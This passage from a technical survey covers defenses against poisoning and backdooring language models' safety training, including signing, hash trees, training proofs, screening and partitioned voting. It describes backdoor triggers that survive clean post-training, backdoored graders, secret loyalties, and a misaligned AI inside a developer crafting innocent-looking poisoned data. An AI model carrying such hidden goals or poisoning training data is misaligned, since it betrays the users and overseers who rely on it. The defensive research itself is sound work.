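A rarer trigger, which the attacker has to place in text that the agent reads, worked much less well. At 4 billion parameters, 1.8% of samples succeeded, and 10.5% of prompts had at least one success in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% would have had a success, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of prompts.

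Post-training on clean data hardly affected the stronger backdoor. The first measure was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either, because the poisoned models matched clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never ran the attacker's command without the trigger.

However, the amount of poison was large. By the paper's count, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the corpus, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. In a single run with the rarer trigger and only 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 samples for 1.4% of prompts. The team also inserted the documents directly into the corpus. The planted behavior was one fixed command, and a change in what the model refuses might not last as well.

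Nobody has yet reported planting a backdoor in a corpus that also contains refusals and moral lessons. Since those lessons would not contain the trigger, there is little reason to expect them to remove the backdoor. The lessons also don't come entirely from the developer. Maini and colleagues made theirs by having a model rewrite harmful web pages, so their safety data is partly derived from text written by strangers.

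### Safety training last

Safety material can be added late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the final 10%. A developer could go further by finishing all training on outside data first, then training for safety only on data it wrote or checked itself.

A small model from Rosati and colleagues shows why the order matters. The model consists of one number, $\theta$, which is also its output. It starts at 0. One harmful example pulls it toward a label $Y$, which is either +1 or −1, and every safe example pulls it back toward 0. If $k$ safe steps follow the harmful one, the result is

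$$\theta = \eta\,(1-\eta)^k\, Y.$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the harmful example moves the output to 0.1 in the direction of $Y$. After 50 safe steps, the output is about 0.0005, so the behavior is almost gone, but the sign of $\theta$ still indicates which label the model learned.

Rosati and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, and varied when a block of training on one task came in a longer run. The earlier the block came, the longer the model tended to take to relearn the task afterwards. The tasks were sorting news articles and writing short descriptions, so this is only indirect evidence about safety. More direct support comes from Souly and colleagues, whose attack mostly failed when harmless examples followed the poisoned ones, and from StruQ, which repaired most of the damage from 100 poisoned examples.

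However, StruQ failed against 500 or more. In the one-number model, every safe example has the same input as the harmful one, but clean late training rarely includes an attacker's trigger.

The last stage also teaches only what its data covers. The model that Tice and colleagues had pretrained on good examples became slightly more misaligned during post-training. They attribute this to the safety data covering dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas their test measured deception and power-seeking. A developer who trains for safety last would need data on every disposition they care about, including those the model learned earlier.

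The final safety stage may not be the last training the model gets, because a customer may fine-tune the finished model. The math experiment by Maini and colleagues shows how quickly safety from late training can weaken. The safety data also has to come from a different source. Olmo 3's supervised and preference training steps both draw on the same public safety datasets, so moving one of them to the end wouldn't change who can write its data.

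### Limiting which parameters outside data can change

Another family of methods divides the model itself. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer decides which part of the network learns from which data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a variant called selective gradient masking. It splits the parameters into a part to keep, $\theta_R$, and a part that the developer can later delete, $\theta_F$. For an example with loss $\ell_i$, the update to the part to keep is

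$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\,(1-s_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_R}\ell_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the developer has flagged the example and 0 otherwise. Flagged examples can therefore change only $\theta_F$. On all other examples, the model has to work with $\theta_F$ set to zero, so that the rest of the network doesn't come to depend on it. After training, the developer sets $\theta_F$ to zero for good.

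The original form of gradient routing blocks learning signals at the network's activations instead of its parameters. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, this interferes more with the learning of other parameters and still lets some flagged information into the part of the network meant to be kept.

The standard training update has no term for where data came from, but $s_i$ could serve as one. A developer could set it to 1 for everything a stranger wrote. So far, the methods sort data by subject to delete dangerous knowledge, and using them against poisoning would raise problems that the existing experiments don't address.

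The timing of the separation matters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of a model that had already finished pretraining. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many smaller networks, and the team added removable experts to it. Gradient masking stops flagged data from updating the original experts but doesn't remove the knowledge already in them. With masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the new experts were removed. Two further mechanisms, one to push existing knowledge out of the original experts and one to direct it into the new ones, were most effective together. Adding only one of them left the score at 65.9% or 70.2%. For poisoning, this suggests that a developer has to divide the parameters before the model trains on the poisoned data.

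A harder problem is that developers collect outside data because it is useful, and deleting $\theta_F$ would remove everything the model learned from that data, including any backdoor. Keeping $\theta_F$ would leave the backdoor working, because the model's behavior depends on all its parameters together. Restricting a contributor to a small part of the model does not protect it by itself. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, compact adapters were enough to make models refuse about 90% of questions on a chosen subject.

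A compromise might be to keep both versions, let the one without $\theta_F$ decide whether to refuse, and let the full model write the answer. The poison could then damage the answers but not the decision to give one. This would require extra computation, and the suggestion is based on the design, not on an experiment. It also depends on correct flags, because a poisoned example that the developer mistakes for its own data would change the version that decides whether to refuse.

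### A written document as the source

A developer can have a model produce safety data from written rules so that fewer people write it. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a short list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and those judgments replace human ones about harmlessness. Deliberative alignment, a later method from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, teaches a reasoning model the text of a safety policy. A grading model that can read the policy then rewards answers that comply. Tice and colleagues name both among the main methods of current alignment work.

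The refusals in *Safety Pretraining* give some evidence for the general idea. Maini and colleagues had a language model write dialogues that followed five rules: acknowledge the request without judging the person, decline clearly, explain why, offer an alternative where possible, and stay respectful. Adding these dialogues lowered the failure rate after math fine-tuning from 33.6% to 25.1%. A reviewer can check the five rules in a minute but could not practically check the whole dataset by hand.

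But a clear instruction doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended lesson. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information, hoping to make a model harder to retrain on dangerous subjects. Training on the altered papers often raised the model's scores on those subjects. The team suspects that the papers made the model familiar enough with the field to guess better, but were too inconsistent to teach it any coherent false belief.

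With fewer writers, each one also has more influence. If a grader picks one rule at random from a 20-rule document for each comparison, someone who changes one rule can influence up to 5% of the judgments. Rando and Tramèr's attacker had to poison about the same share, one comparison at a time. But an edit to a short document is much easier to notice, especially if several people must approve each change.

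The grading model is the weaker point because nobody can review it by reading it. A backdoored grader would act like a poisoned reward model, while the document would still look sound. A grader could also pass hidden traits to a student model with the same base model, or follow an instruction in an outsider's prompt.

A second grader built on a different base model should help, since an attacker would then have to compromise both. The developer could have a person review the cases where the graders disagree. Two graders trained on the same web text might still share a backdoor from pretraining.

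### Later data that resembles the safety data

The dispositions a model learns from safety data have to survive later training, however the developer produced that data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that these dispositions survive better when the later training data is less similar to the safety data.

The team started with Llama 2 models that had no safety training and a collection of 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers. For each later task, they compared the model's internal representations of the safety examples with those of the task examples. They then trained one model on the 5,000 most similar safety examples and another on the 5,000 least similar, fine-tuned both on the task, and measured how often each gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. They also trained a model on the entire collection.

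| Later fine-tuning data | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 7B, all 7,774 | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar | 13B, all 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless lists | 74.3% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 69.7% | 64.0% | 80.7% | 76.3% | 73.3% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 44.7% | 39.7% | 32.3% | 52.8% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 39.0% | 35.7% | 29.7% | 80.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

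The least similar examples gave a safer model in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the smaller model with harmful examples. Hsiung and colleagues report a maximum difference of 10.33 points, on the summary task with the larger model, but one of their tests with only 1,000 safety examples shows a difference of 11.7 points.

On the larger model, the least similar examples had some of their advantage before any later fine-tuning. The model gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time with those examples and 16.7% with the most similar ones, so durability can't explain the whole difference. The amount of safety data also mattered more than which examples were chosen. Using the entire collection beat the best selection of 5,000 in seven of eight cases, often by more than the gap between the two selections.

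The choice of examples did combine well with other defenses. When the team added Wang and colleagues' secret-marked refusals to the Alpaca data, the smaller model's rate fell to 14.7% with similar safety examples and 5.7% with dissimilar ones. The defense was much weaker against the 100 harmless lists, where the rates stayed at 62.7% and 58.3%.

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that a provider with several safety-trained models could measure which one's safety data least resembles a customer's upload and fine-tune that one. They also say developers should keep their safety data private, because someone who has it could choose fine-tuning data that resembles it.

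The case for keeping safety data secret is weaker than the case for measuring similarity. The experiments fitted the safety data to a known task, while an attacker would have to fit a task to known safety data, which the team did not test. A malicious customer also has little need to know the safety data, because one hundred harmful examples produced unsafe answers 64% to 81% of the time, whichever safety data the model had learned from. Secrecy would matter more if the provider's checks caught harmful examples and the customer had to rely on harmless-looking data.

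Keeping a dataset private also prevents outsiders from checking it for poisoned examples. Privacy may be hard to maintain when the data comes from a written document. If a developer publishes the rules but not the examples, anyone with a similar model could use the rules to generate examples that closely resemble the private ones.

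## Signing training data and recording what was used

Secret markers, source tags and separate training stages all require the developer to know where each example came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptography can provide much of this information. It can also let a customer or regulator check the developer's account of what went into a model instead of trusting it.

### From a signed record to a released model

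The full chain has four steps:

1. A contributor signs each record, such as a harmful request paired with a refusal.
2. The developer combines all the records into one short value and publishes it before training.
3. The training job produces evidence that it used those records and no others.
4. A gate checks the signatures and the evidence before anyone can release the model.

To sign records, a contributor needs a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. A program computes the signature from the private key and the record. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the record, and the check fails if a single character of the record has changed. Producing a valid signature for a new record should be infeasible without the private key.

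The second step uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same value. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, compute one hash for each record:

$$\ell_i = H(x_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, m_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the answer, and $m_i$ gives the record's source, its license and the version of the code that processed it. The hash covers the source, so later relabeling a stranger's record as the developer's own would change the hash.

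A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results the same way until only one value, the root, is left. The developer publishes the root.

### A tree with four records

A toy hash function is enough to show how the tree works. Suppose four refusal examples have the hashes 12, 45, 78 and 33, and the rule for combining two values is

$$h(a, b) = (3a + 5b) \bmod 97,$$

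the remainder after dividing $3a + 5b$ by 97. Someone then alters the third record, and its hash becomes 79.

| Value | Original records | Third record altered |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four records | 12, 45, 78, 33 | 12, 45, 79, 33 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 67 | 67 |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 11 | 14 |
| Root | 62 | 77 |

If the developer has published 62, anyone who rebuilds the tree from the altered records gets 77 and knows the records have changed. Comparing the two trees level by level also identifies the altered record, since only the values above it differ.

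An attacker can easily defeat the toy function by also changing the fourth hash from 33 to 13, which gives 62 again. With a secure hash function, nobody can find such a substitute in practice, and all the systems described below depend on this.

The tree also provides a short proof that a record belongs to the dataset. To prove this for the third record, the developer reveals its hash, the neighboring hash 33, and the hash 67 from the other half of the tree. The verifier computes 11 and then 62, without seeing the other three records. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one value to the proof, so a proof for a record in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, which has roughly 2.3 million prompts, would need 22.

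### Proving what the training job did

A published root commits the developer to a list of records, but the developer could still train on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem, known as proof of training data. Its method relies on the fact that language models tend to fit recently seen examples unusually well for a while, which leaves traces of the data in saved copies of the model.

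*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that such traces can confirm that a developer used the declared data but do not rule out additional, undeclared data. In the paper's tests, the method rarely detected added data. This is a serious gap in the defense against poisoning, because an attacker usually adds examples without changing the rest.

Akgül and colleagues close the gap with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private data behind it. For each training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed records and that the new parameters follow from the old ones under the declared settings. Another procedure merges the proofs for all steps into one. When the team secretly changed the learning rate or another optimizer setting, the proof failed immediately.

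The method covers only adapters, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes as the natural starting point for such proofs because the large base model stays fixed. Each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 has 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take about 15 hours for the smaller adapter and 27 hours for the larger one. Doubling the length of the training texts to 4,096 tokens raised the smaller adapter's time to 40 seconds per step. The final proof was a file of about 4 megabytes and took less than 0.2 seconds to check.

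The same proof can enforce limits on the mix of data. Let $e_t$ mark the records chosen at step $t$, let $M$ assign each record to a category, and let $\gamma$ list the largest number allowed from each category. The developer proves that

$$\sum_t M e_t \le \gamma$$

without revealing which records it chose. Akgül and colleagues set limits for categories such as safety, medicine and finance, and no run exceeded them. If each category were a contributor instead, the proof could show that nobody had supplied more than an agreed number of examples.

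### Replaying a random sample of steps

Liu and Sharma's method also works for pretraining, where proving every step would be far too slow. The training job writes a signed log entry for each step, containing a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the parameters before and after the step. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove or reorder entries unnoticed. The system decides at random whether to repeat a step and compare the results, but only after that step's entry is final. A dishonest trainer therefore cannot behave well only on the steps that the system will check.

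The system computes the fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a narrow random matrix $Q$ and hashing the result. A change $\Delta$ to the weights goes undetected only if $\Delta Q = 0$, which requires changing many parameters at once. The team also trained a model with 100 million parameters to evade the fingerprint, but could not meaningfully change the model's outputs without detection.

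In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system repeated 1% of the steps. For the largest model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

How well random checks work against poisoning depends on how many steps the poison touches. If undeclared data enters $k$ steps and the system repeats each step with probability $p$, the chance of catching at least one is

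$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a dishonest trainer adds 200 undeclared examples to a dataset of 100,000 and trains in batches of 32.

| Placement of the 200 examples | Steps affected | Detection, 1% of steps repeated | Detection, 10% of steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | about 194 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Packed together | 7 | 7% | 52% |

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in any amount large enough for an effective attack, but they spread that data evenly through training. Data packed together would be much harder to catch. Packing might also weaken the attack, though poison grouped at the end of fine-tuning often still worked in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A developer could respond by repeating more steps near the end.

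A trainer could also rerun the job until the random checks miss its cheating. To prevent this, the verifier issues a fresh number for each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

The low-overhead version runs the signing program on the trainer's own machine, and the log can be trusted only if that program can. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. A slower version replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly.

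### A cheaper proof with a weaker conclusion

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid proving the training steps at all. Their setting is a hospital that wants a model's answers to come from approved patient data. The hospital signs the root of the dataset's hash tree. A company then fine-tunes a model and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. For each layer $j$, the proof covers the change in the weights and a number computed from it:

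$$\Delta W_j = W_j - W_{0,j}, \qquad B_j = \langle \Delta W_j, v_j \rangle.$$

The vector $v_j$ depends on the hospital's signature and on random values the company chose, and $B_j$ is the inner product of the two vectors. The proof shows that the signature is valid and that the company did this arithmetic correctly.

Neither equation depends on how $\Delta W_j$ came about. A company with a validly signed dataset could train on different data, insert the resulting weight change, and satisfy both equations. Namazi and colleagues say the proof rules out a model that never saw the approved data, but their formal definition of a forgery covers only the use of a dataset that the hospital did not sign. The system therefore shows that the company holds an approved dataset and has committed to a particular weight change, but not that training on the dataset produced that change.

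The proof times are also uncertain. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 800 medical examples and reports that producing a proof on a laptop takes 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. But the paper lists the same times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, and its comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds.

Some other proofs cover a model's test performance rather than its training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a model with hidden weights achieves a stated score on chosen test sequences. A score on sequences that lack a backdoor's trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

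### Checking the evidence before release

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate for the last step of the chain. The developer makes signed, checkable statements, called attestations, about how it produced a model: the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware and the logs. Each attestation includes a hash of the model file, so nobody can attach a good record to a different model.

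The gate verifies the signatures, scans the files, and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. It also writes an audit record of the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model until someone supplies the missing evidence or repackages the file. The gate can also check datasets and adapters before they enter training.

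A developer can sign a false attestation about its data, and the signature will still be valid. The proofs above are evidence that an attestation is true, so a gate that also required one of them would be harder to pass with a false attestation.

| System | What a passed check establishes | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | A known party made these claims about this exact file | Not yet measured | Worked example only |
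| Liu and Sharma | Training probably followed the declared data and procedure | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Pretraining, 100 million to 2 billion parameters |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every adapter update used committed data and kept to the limits | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Adapters, up to 200,000 examples in the main dataset |
| Namazi and colleagues | The company holds a signed dataset and has committed to a weight change | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, or 122 seconds | 8 billion parameters, 800 examples |

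For a developer worried about undeclared data, Liu and Sharma's system currently offers the best balance of strength and overhead, although it has only handled models far smaller than frontier models. Akgül and colleagues' proof gives more certainty and suits a fine-tuning service, where the adapter is small and the customer may want proof of what happened to their data.

### What a valid signature leaves open

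A valid signature shows whose key signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the record is benign. The same limit applies to the whole chain, which can show that a training job used a particular dataset even if that dataset was poisoned. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor. How much the chain helps therefore depends on who the attacker is.

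Signing and recording training data works best against an intruder who breaks into the developer's storage. If the intruder edits a signed refusal, the signature fails and the root changes, and if they add an unsigned record, the gate can reject it. To succeed, the intruder has to steal a private key or reach the data before anyone signs it. Attackers can reach web text this way because its authors do not sign it for training. The developer can sign its own copy of a page, but this only preserves what the page contained when it was copied. Similarly, the developer's teacher model can produce authentic records that carry an outsider's instructions.

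The chain does not stop a dishonest annotator who is authorized to contribute. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, 212 reversed comparisons were enough to compromise a reward model. If those comparisons had been signed, all 212 signatures would have been valid, the root would have included the comparisons, and the training proof would have passed. But if a reviewer later catches one suspicious comparison, they can use its signature to find everything else the same person submitted. The annotator also cannot easily deny having written the comparison, unless someone else had access to the key.

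An insider who controls the keys can defeat the chain. A developer may hold its annotators' private keys for convenience, especially if it employs hundreds of annotators. The insider can then write new records, sign them in other people's names and rebuild the tree, and every check will pass. Liu and Sharma's system has a similar weakness in the master key that certifies its signing program. Namazi and colleagues assume that the authority signing the data is honest, so their guarantees do not cover this attacker.

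The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means that no one can complete a sensitive action alone. Annotators could hold their own keys, and separate teams could approve datasets, run the training, and operate the gate. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve every dataset change and model release. They also suggest dividing work on data filters among teams so that no insider understands the complete system. They concede that this reduces productivity, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who see the whole system.

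Akgül and colleagues suggest that an independent registry record the dataset's root and the training settings before training begins. After that, even an insider with every key cannot replace the dataset without leaving a mismatch. But the registry does not help if the insider poisons the data before the developer registers the root.

### Tracking data or only auditing models

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, compares three levels of protection. Forethought is most concerned about secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee, or a misaligned AI system working inside the company.

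| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against swapping the released model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof tracking of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Forethought expects that Plan B will ultimately be insufficient. A company that tracks its training data can filter it before training or use the saved data to guide its audits. Without tracking, an attacker can insert data without leaving a record, and auditors then have to find an unknown trigger or hidden goal by examining only the model. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies were still at Plan C, where an attacker may not need to poison anything because replacing the released model is easier.

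Forethought offers this prediction as a judgment in what it calls a rough research note, and has not tested it. The experiments on poisoned refusals and instruction hierarchies support part of it, since models with working backdoors passed the ordinary tests. However, without being given the trigger, Microsoft's scanner caught most simple backdoors, and Huang and colleagues removed most of theirs. Audits alone may therefore be enough against crude attacks.

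Tracking does not guarantee success either. Plan A gives the defender the evidence, but someone still has to recognize the poison in it. The screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tested missed nearly all of a dishonest supplier's poison, even though they could read every record.

Forethought nevertheless recommends putting about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A. It reasons that companies are most likely to rely on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, before they have built the tracking systems. It considers Plan B acceptable only as a temporary measure.

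Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue for securing the infrastructure and auditing the data together. To secure the infrastructure, they recommend storage where data can't be changed once written, copies in separate locations, regular re-hashing, and a log of every filter and transformation. To audit the data, they recommend filters for poisoned content, records of where data came from, and methods for tracing a model's behavior to particular examples.

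Write-once storage preserves any poison that was in the data when it arrived, so the data also needs an audit. The audit means little if someone can replace the data afterwards, which write-once storage is meant to prevent. Because both can fail, Banerjee and Aarne add audits of the finished model and monitoring while it is in use.

They also want NIST to write voluntary standards that cover data tracking, access controls and insider threats. The standards would have three levels, based on the attacker:

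| Level | Attacker's team | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 experienced people | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | About 100 people | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | About 1,000 people | Up to about $1 billion |

Government agencies could then consider a developer's level when they buy AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne think that level 1 is feasible with known methods but that the highest level still needs fundamental research.

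Companies today publish much less specific information. Anthropic's summary of its training data lists kinds of sources, so an outsider could not use it to check whether the company used a particular record. Anyone can compute a root for Olmo 3's public data, but the root does not prove that the released model was trained on exactly those records.

### Cost and privacy

Recording data costs far less than proving what happened to it, though critics can reasonably object that these systems are expensive. A typical hash takes 32 bytes and a typical signature 64, so hashes and signatures for the whole Olmo 3 fine-tuning set would fit in about 218 megabytes, which a small developer could afford to store.

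Saving a complete history of the training run takes a lot of storage. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the parameters and the optimizer's two running averages take about 24 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. Saving them after each of 10,000 steps would take more than 240 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne warn of major storage bottlenecks for this reason, and Liu and Sharma's fingerprints are one way to avoid them.

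Zero-knowledge proofs of full training are still impractical for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If that time grew in proportion to model size, a 10-billion-parameter model would need roughly a quarter of an hour per step.

The staff time required may be a greater obstacle than the computing. Every approval and quarantined file interrupts somebody's work, and Banerjee and Aarne expect these interruptions to discourage adoption. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often their gate would stop harmless files.

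Privacy is a concern because training data may include medical records, customers' files or trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs largely address this concern. When Akgül and colleagues hid which examples were in each batch, an adversary trained to guess them from the proofs did no better than chance. This concealment increased proving time by about 6%.

Human judgments are a harder case because no program can recompute them. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study calculations that depend on outside answers, such as a person's opinion or the result of an experiment. They prove that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge method can cover all such calculations, even with very long computing times. But if the outside source signs each answer, efficient zero-knowledge verification is possible for all of them. With signed ratings, a developer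 could in principle prove that it computed a result from its annotators' real judgments, without revealing what they rated.

But hidden data is also harder for outsiders to inspect. A regulator can confirm that a secret dataset never changed but can't check it for poisoned examples. One solution would be to give a few trusted auditors access to the records and everyone else only the proofs.

### Data that the training run creates

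Some training data doesn't exist until training is underway, such as the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning and synthetic data that a developer generates partway through. Nobody can sign this data or include it in a root before training begins. Akgül and colleagues' method starts from a fixed dataset, so it does not directly fit this case. Liu and Sharma's log fits better because it records each batch when the training job uses it.

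A hash of the model's answer shows only that the answer existed at that step. To explain where it came from, the developer would also have to record the prompt, the model version, the random seed and the score the answer received. Someone could then generate the answer again and compare the two. It is difficult to reproduce an answer exactly on large clusters, because small differences in the order of calculations can change the output.

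Forethought describes an attack in which someone with access to the half-trained model could use it to design data that looks innocent but pushes the parameters toward a hidden goal. It therefore suggests using data created during training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin. Banerjee and Aarne want a record of which model generated each synthetic example, to guard against the transfer of hidden traits. This transfer works best when a model trains on its own output.

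### Using the records after an attack

Records of training data can be useful even if they did not prevent poisoning. Suppose a user reports that a strange phrase makes a released model ignore its refusals. The developer now knows the trigger but not how it got in. With records, the developer can search the training data for the phrase, find who signed the matching examples, examine everything else from the same source, and list the other models trained on that source's data.

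The search can also help repair the model. Training against a known trigger can fail if the examples cover the wrong kind of request, and the original poisoned examples would show which kind to cover. If the developer prefers to retrain, Akgül and colleagues propose replaying only the affected steps without the bad records and issuing a new proof for the result.

An investigation could still fail, because the poisoned examples may not contain the phrase the user noticed or anything else that looks suspicious, as when a model picks up a trait from lists of numbers. A log is also little use if the person under investigation keeps it, so the people who can change the training data should not be able to change the record of that data's history.

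## Screening data and limiting each contributor's influence

Records can show who supplied an example, but not whether it is safe to train on. Developers can screen examples for poison and design the training so that any poison they miss has little effect on the model.

### What content screens catch

A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless, so it is best at catching poisoned examples with openly harmful answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues say in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that toxicity filters might detect some of the examples they used to plant jailbreaks. Safety data is unusually hard to screen this way because the developer's own examples also contain harmful text, and deleting all of it would remove much of the safety training data. Refusal examples start with harmful requests, and harmlessness comparisons often include a harmful answer for the model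 to avoid.

A quality score rates how useful or well written an example is, and the developer keeps the highest-rated examples. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues found that this selection removes many openly harmful examples but misses some poisoned data.

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$,

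$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right).$$

If the model gives each token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect perplexity filters to catch some of the poison that trains a model to produce gibberish. In the instruction hierarchy experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues, perplexity filters did not reliably catch the poisoned examples.

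Even an imperfect screen forces the attacker to submit more poisoned examples. If it catches a share $c$ of them and the attack needs $n_p$ to get through, the attacker has to submit about $n_p/(1-c)$. A screen that catches 90% therefore makes the attacker submit ten times as many, which also leaves more evidence. But a screen can also flag clean examples. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, the developer would have to read or throw away about 22,700 clean prompts.

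### Splitting the data and voting

Partitioning limits what poison can do without having to recognize it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the method for models that sort inputs into categories:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of several parts, based only on that example's content.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, with fixed random settings, so the same part always produces the same model.
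3. Every model votes on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one part and leaves the others exactly as they were. It can therefore change one model and, on any given input, one vote. Let $V_1$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $V_2$ the number for the runner-up. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After $k$ such changes, the gap is at least $V_1 - V_2 - 2k$, so the winner cannot lose if

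$$V_1 - V_2 > 2k.$$

Suppose 20 models split 15 to 5. Four poisoned examples can at worst make the vote 11 to 9, so they cannot change the outcome. Five can force a 10–10 tie, and the answer then depends on the tie-breaking rule.

The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. It applies to each input separately, including a prompt with a trigger that the developer has never seen. The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to start from. If at most four training examples are poisoned and the models vote 15 to 5, the majority answer would have been the same without the poisoned examples.

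How many parts one change can affect depends on how the developer assigns examples to parts. Altering an example is the same as removing the old version and adding a new one, so it can affect two parts. Levine and Feizi ignore the label when assigning an example, so reversing a label affects only one part. The same approach should work for preference comparisons. Screening before the split can also let one change affect two parts. If a developer keeps the 10,000 highest-rated examples, for instance, adding one can push out another that belongs to a different part. Keeping every example that meets a fixed score avoids this.

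The guarantee grows with the number of parts, but each model then has less data to learn from. On a dataset of handwritten digits, at least half of the test images kept their correct label despite more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the same was true for only nine added or removed images. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no defense can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a set of $N$. They proved this for several simple kinds of task. The limit applies to partitioning because a model trained on fewer than $n$ examples learns too little, so the data supports at most $N/n$ useful votes.

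### Guarantees for generated text

A language model's answer is harder to put to a vote. There are vastly more possible answers than image categories, and each token affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker (February 2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on one token at a time, with every model continuing from the tokens that have already won. They define two guarantees against $k$ changes to the training data:

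- **Stability** means that no such changes can replace the winning token with any other.
- **Validity** means that no such changes can make one particular harmful token win.

Validity usually tolerates more poison. Suppose the harmful token has no votes in the 15–5 vote. After seven changes, it can have 7 votes against 8 for the original winner, so it needs an eighth change to win. By comparison, five changes were enough to put the winning token at risk from the runner-up.

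Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into 20 parts and used DPO to train 20 copies of each of three open models, with about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Twenty parts can withstand at most nine changes, because ten can turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Measure | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
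| Prompts whose first token cannot change | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| The same, with a run-off between the top two tokens | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Prompts whose first token cannot become the harmful one | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average number of opening tokens that cannot change | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.25–0.5 |
| Average number of tokens before harmful text becomes possible | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

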